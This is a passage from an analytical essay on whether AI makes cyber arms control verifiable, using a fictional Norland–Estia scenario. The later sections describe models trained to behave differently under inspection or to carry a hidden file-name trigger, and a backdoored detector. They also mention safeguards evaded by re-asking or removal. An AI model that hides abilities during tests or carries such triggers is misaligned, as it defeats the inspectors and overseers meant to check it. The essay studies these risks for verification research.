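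Outsiders can only hold a state to these rules if they know which state acted. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* proposes scoring state operations by how much human control they keep, but assumes they have already been traced. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats which state's system acted, who deployed it and who ordered the deployment as separate questions, because answering one doesn't settle the others. In a Chinese case it examines, the public evidence identifies the actor but not who gave the order. The paper also cites the Tallinn Manual's view that an attack's origin in government networks is "usually insufficient evidence" against that government. Norland's case against Estia is weaker still, because it rests on a railway company's server.

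### The Binance theft

Attribution can still be quick. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea two days later, according to Radcliffe in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. It did this even though the thieves had used a mechanism that destroyed their tools and traces as they went. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that they also automated the laundering and moved money to a new wallet every 25 seconds.

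The case is only a partial answer to Reinhold and Reuter. An investigator quoted by Greig thought the laundering relied on ordinary automation under human oversight, not on an AI agent. The thieves also had to move the stolen funds through public records of transactions, which people who sabotage a radar network don't have to do. The FBI also knew the group, having blamed it for a $1.4 billion theft the year before. The day before the FBI's alert, a British expert on financial crime had told Radcliffe that she suspected North Korea. It often makes sense to suspect a known offender, but someone who plants a false trail relies on that habit.

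The FBI also had less to lose from a mistake than Norland would. The FBI used its finding to ask companies to block certain payments, whereas a government considering a military response needs much stronger evidence.

### Showing that a state was not involved

Estia, by contrast, has to show that it did not attack the radars. Reinhold and Reuter outline a way to do this in a chapter of Reinhold's dissertation.

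Military and intelligence networks connect to the outside world through gateway computers. Estia would have every gateway record when each connection began and ended, which network was at the other end, and how much data passed through. The gateways would not store the content, and they could shorten the addresses so that the records don't identify individual machines. Estia would add a cryptographic signature to each new entry so that anyone could detect later changes. It would protect the gateways' recording rules in the same way, making it harder to secretly omit connections.

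After the intrusion, Norland asks for the records from the hours when it took place. Norland or a neutral body, perhaps at the UN, looks for connections from Estia's military and intelligence networks to the radar network or the railway server. Some routine traffic with the railway may turn up, so the inspectors check whether any of it matches the intrusion in time and volume. If none does, Norland has less reason to blame Estia. Since the records are plain text, Estia could send them within minutes. Estia would have to keep them for a long time, because many intruders go unnoticed for months. Reinhold cites industry reports that put the worldwide average time to detection at 146 days in 2016 and 56 days in 2019.

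The records can't show who the real attacker was. Estia also runs the system itself, so it could leave out a whole gateway, and Norland would notice only if its own records contained a connection missing from Estia's. Accurate records might also expose Estia's operations against a third country. Reinhold therefore calls the method a way of making innocence plausible, and presents it as a concept that nobody has built yet.

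The biggest gap is that Estia could have hired hackers or worked from civilian computers. Reinhold admits that no technical measure can prevent this. Recording civilian traffic as well would close part of the gap, but he rules out such surveillance.

AI agents probably widen this gap. Reinhold expects a long operation to leave at least some traces in the records, because attackers usually keep a channel to the target open. An agent that works mostly by itself needs much less contact. Just Security describes small AI models that attackers could leave on a hacked computer to make decisions without outside guidance. A state could launch such an agent from a rented computer and never contact it from a military network. Its records would then look the same as those of a state that had done nothing.

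## Does AI make cyber arms control impossible, or could it help?

If a state attacks through agents with no link to its military networks, inspectors have little behaviour to check. This is a reason to limit what states may own rather than what they do, but AI makes that harder too. Inspectors already can't count software in any useful way, and when they find an AI model, they also can't tell what they have found.

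Analysts can usually work out what an ordinary program does by taking it apart, as they did with Stuxnet. A model is a black box, so they can't tell from its files whether it can break into a network. A military model may also look just like a civilian one. Reinhold and Reuter write that only the owner's declared purpose separates the two. Their test for cyber weapons depends on readable code, so it would be hard to apply to a model. The term "AI" is also too loose for a treaty. SIPRI uses it as a "catch-all term" for techniques that solve problems once left to human thinking.

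Reinhold and Reuter conclude that AI code is "immune to any kind of countability". Yet in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, another chapter of the same book, Reinhold finds things to measure. The two claims are mostly consistent if the first covers only the code files. The second chapter also looks at what surrounds those files, such as the training data and the limited number of large computing centres in a country.

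Reinhold and Reuter's first claim is still too strong where it rules out any classification of an AI system's performance. Testers can run a model and see what it achieves, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does regularly. But a test only shows the least a model can do, and an inspector who has to confirm that a model stays below a limit needs to know the most it can do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says its results probably understate some models' abilities slightly, because the testers didn't try to get the best performance out of them.

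### Four places to set a limit

The companion chapter lists four points where a treaty could apply: the training data, the classifiers, the model and the effector. Suppose Norland and Estia, after their crisis, agree to ban AI systems that attack foreign networks on their own. Norland's army has such a system, called Heron.

Heron learned from recordings of old break-ins, a collection of exploits and thousands of practice runs in simulated networks. The treaty could restrict the trade in such data, a possibility Reinhold and Reuter also raise because a system's performance depends heavily on its training. But Norland's defenders need the same recordings to train software that detects intruders, and data are as easy to copy as exploits.

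Classifiers sort what Heron finds into categories, such as a mail server with a known flaw, a decoy or a hospital. The two countries could require every system to recognise hospitals and leave them alone. Reinhold and his colleagues favour similar bans on certain uses. But a classifier that recognises hospitals is just as useful to someone who wants to attack them.

Norland could promise not to sell or share the trained model, but Estia would have no way to know whether a copy had left the country.

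The effector is the part that acts, such as the weapon on an armed drone. In Heron, it is the software that sends exploits and starts payloads. Without it, Heron could only list weak points, which Norland might use to repair its own network. The treaty could therefore allow the model but require a person to approve each use of the effector. This is probably the most useful of the four limits, because the effector causes the damage. It is also the easiest to evade, since Norland could remove the approval step once the inspectors have left.

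### Measuring a computing centre

Norland needed a large computing centre to train Heron. Inspectors could measure its power supply, cooling and bandwidth, and check its network connections and staff. The power supply limits how many chips can run at once. Almost all the electricity turns into heat, so inspectors could use the cooling system to check the power figure that Norland declares. Bandwidth limits how much data can enter and leave. The network connections may show that a supposedly civilian site is connected to a military command, and inspectors would have reason to question a university laboratory that employs forty intelligence officers.

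Later work has taken a similar approach. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023), which shares its title with Reinhold's chapter, considers inspections, visible features of weapons and limits on computing hardware. An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, says limits on the computing used for training are the most straightforward to verify, because data centres and their power sources are visible. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a proposal to track the computing that each country uses for military AI, much as inspectors track nuclear material.

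These measurements show how much computing a site can do, but not what the computing is for. The same chips could train Heron in January and a weather model in February. The measurements are also much better at detecting training than use. AISI estimated that one run of a capable Chinese model against its simulated company network cost about $46, and nobody would notice the electricity for that on a meter. Estia might therefore detect that Norland was training a very large model, but it would not detect an attack by a finished one.

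### Checking what a model has learned

The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at a US national laboratory, describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and find no equivalent of this test for AI. Researchers have suggested substitutes, but all have serious gaps.

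Norland could declare the data it used to train Heron and let inspectors train a second model on the same data. If the two models behave alike, Norland probably declared everything important. But training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so the same data can produce different models, and inspectors would have to decide how much difference to accept. Repeating the training of a very large model would be extremely expensive, and it would leave the inspectors with a working copy of Heron.

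They could instead give Heron test inputs, for example by placing it in a simulated network. If it attacks, they have caught Norland, but if it doesn't, they have learned much less, because Norland may have trained it not to attack during tests or to attack only when it finds a particular file name.

Explainable AI might reveal such a trigger, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that attempts to trace what happens inside a model are not mature enough to provide evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Norland's experts would have good reason to dispute such evidence. Norland would also be unlikely to accept the loss of performance that these methods bring while it suspected Estia of cheating.

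A second AI could check Heron in far more situations than people have time for. Both governments would then have to trust the checker, which is also a black box. Whoever trained it may have taught it to overlook something, and a checker trained on similar data may have the same blind spots as Heron.

Fujimoto and Benz therefore think it may be too early for binding limits. They point to confidence-building measures, in which states share information about their military AI research without agreeing to reductions. Help Net Security describes a more demanding version, in which states first agree which parts of their models, code, training data and logs to show inspectors, with protection for secrets. Each state would still decide which models to declare.

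### A coding model that can hack

Heron is a convenient example because Norland built it for one purpose. Reinhold's 2022 proposals also assume that developers train a military system for a specific task, so it has a military dataset to declare and military categories to inspect. But developers don't train the strongest models of 2026 for a specific task.

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model for programming. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, Z.ai kept the previous version's base model and made every improvement by training it further, which is called post-training. Z.ai described the model's hacking abilities as "emergent", which suggests that they appeared as a by-product. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding vulnerabilities, slightly ahead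 of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8 percent. It was much weaker than Mythos 5 at building exploits, completing 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247 in a six-hour version of the test that Wang and colleagues developed.

Some models' hacking ability may be intended rather than a by-product of other training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories deliberately train their models to be better at cyber tasks. The difference matters less for arms control than it seems. A company can create a hacking tool by accident, and if it does so on purpose, an inspector still can't learn this from the label "coding model", even though the label is accurate.

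Three of the four points of control become very hard to use with such a model. The training data are mostly ordinary code, no separate military classifier exists, and the effector may be only permission to run commands on a computer, which every coding assistant needs. The fourth point is the model itself, which millions of people may use for harmless work.

Reinhold had partly recognised this change by January 2025. In the paper he wrote with colleagues, he describes foundation models, which a supplier trains for general tasks and a customer then trains further on its own data. An army could buy or download one and do the secret part of the training itself. The large, visible stage of training would then be civilian, and inspectors would have to look for a much smaller military one.

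The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a US think tank, draws a harsher conclusion. It calls treating AI as a weapon that states can count and cap a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose capability. States compete over what they need to produce it, such as computing power, chip factories and skilled people. This is a strong objection to counting AI models, but a weaker one to Reinhold's companion chapter, since he would measure computing power and staff, among other things.

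### Two governments try to control models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's understanding was that the US government told it to suspend access to Fable 5 because someone had found a way around the model's safeguards (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a program's code and fix any flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same and that defenders do this every day. A senior official instead blamed the company's response to the government's concerns, in comments to Lawrence (2026, *Trump admin says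 Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The order proved that a government can withdraw a model within hours if the model runs only on its owner's computers. It also showed how difficult dual use has become, because the request that alarmed officials was, according to Anthropic, to repair software.

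In October 2026 China proposed export rules for 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover the installation of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. An attacker abroad could therefore still use a Chinese model over the internet, whereas the American order stopped this kind of access to American models. The draft would also exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

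Neither measure is arms control in Reinhold's sense, because each government restricted its own companies for its own reasons and accepted no limit on its armed forces. Still, both show that states are willing to regulate models, and a treaty could use some of the same licensing offices.

### A lead of about half a year

A day after the American order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 (*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*), an open-weight model whose files anyone can download, copy and run. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rated it as probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but still far behind the strongest closed American models. Given that gap, Uren (2026) went too far at the time in arguing, two weeks after the release, that such models had made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless.

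Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, though. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't prove that the gap grew again. AISI also warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview.

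Once a company has published a model, no government can recall it. Users can remove the safeguards, and no company watches what they do. When DeepSeek's model refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times. Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to create working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Axios reports that researchers found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

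If Norland and Estia ban the newest closed models, they gain about half a year before similar abilities are free to download. That delay would help somewhat the people who repair software. A longer-lasting limit would have to cover the release of open-weight models everywhere, including in countries that have no dispute with either state.

### Recognising altered weapons

Reinhold and Reuter also think AI could help inspectors. They suggest using it to look for inconsistencies in the information that states exchange, or for military sites in satellite pictures. The same method might help to find undeclared computing centres. Their more original idea is to track cyber weapons as they spread.

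Suppose one of Norland's exploits leaks, and a criminal group adds a new payload and adapts the code to another version of the target software. A search for the exact file would miss the altered version, because changing a single character breaks the match. A machine learning system could learn which features tend to survive such changes and estimate how closely a file resembles the original. Security companies already compare new malware with samples from earlier attacks in this way, partly to identify the attackers by their habits and tools.

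The method needs a sample, so it works for weapons that have leaked or been used, but not for a secret stockpile. AI may also weaken it, because Reinhold and Reuter assumed that people who reuse code change it slightly. A model that writes software well could rewrite the whole program, and an attacker with a copy of the detector could repeat this until the resemblance to the original disappears.

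### What a digital seal proves

To inspect a stockpile, Norland and Estia would need a detector that reveals no secrets. Reinhold and Reuter propose an AI system that examines a file and returns only "weapon" or "no weapon". They count the system's black-box nature as an advantage here, because the inspectors would not see how it reached its answer or what the file contains.

Estia and Norland would first develop the detector together and agree that it works. They would then calculate its hash, a number that changes if anyone alters the detector, like the hashes in ExTRUST. Before an inspection in Norland, Estia's inspectors would calculate the hash again. If it matched the original, Norland's engineers would run the detector on their files, and the inspectors would see only the results.

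A matching seal proves that this is the detector both sides approved, but not that the detector is correct. If a Norlandic programmer had secretly trained it to pass every file containing a certain phrase before both sides sealed it, the number would still match at every inspection. Norland also still chooses which files to present, and the seal doesn't cover the computer that runs the detector, which could display "no weapon" whatever the result.

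Lueck (2019) explains in *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control* that machine learning systems produce probabilities, and that people decide what to do with them. Norland and Estia would also have to agree how certain the detector must be before it reports a weapon. A low threshold detects more weapons but flags more harmless files.

### One million files

Even a good detector would produce many false accusations. Suppose Norland presents 1,000,000 files, of which 100 are weapons. The detector flags 99 percent of the weapons and 1 percent of the harmless files.

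| | Files | Reported as weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless files | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only about one in a hundred of the detector's reports is right. To find out which, someone would have to open the files, which the detector was meant to make unnecessary. At ten minutes per file, this would take one person about 42 weeks. Running the detector again wouldn't help, because it would probably make the same mistakes.

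The result improves if inspectors know where to look. If the same 100 weapons were among 10,000 files on one military unit's servers, the detector would flag 99 weapons and 99 harmless files, so half the flagged files would be weapons. Such a detector is therefore more useful for following up a specific suspicion than for searching a whole army's computers.

The one weapon that it misses is still a problem, because Norland can copy that file as often as it likes. By contrast, a country that hides one missile out of a hundred gains little.

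Negotiators of the nuclear test ban faced a similar choice in 1963. They could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake with the instruments they had, and inspections to check would also have created chances to spy. According to the article in War on the Rocks, the number of inspections each side would accept was a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could tolerate. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.
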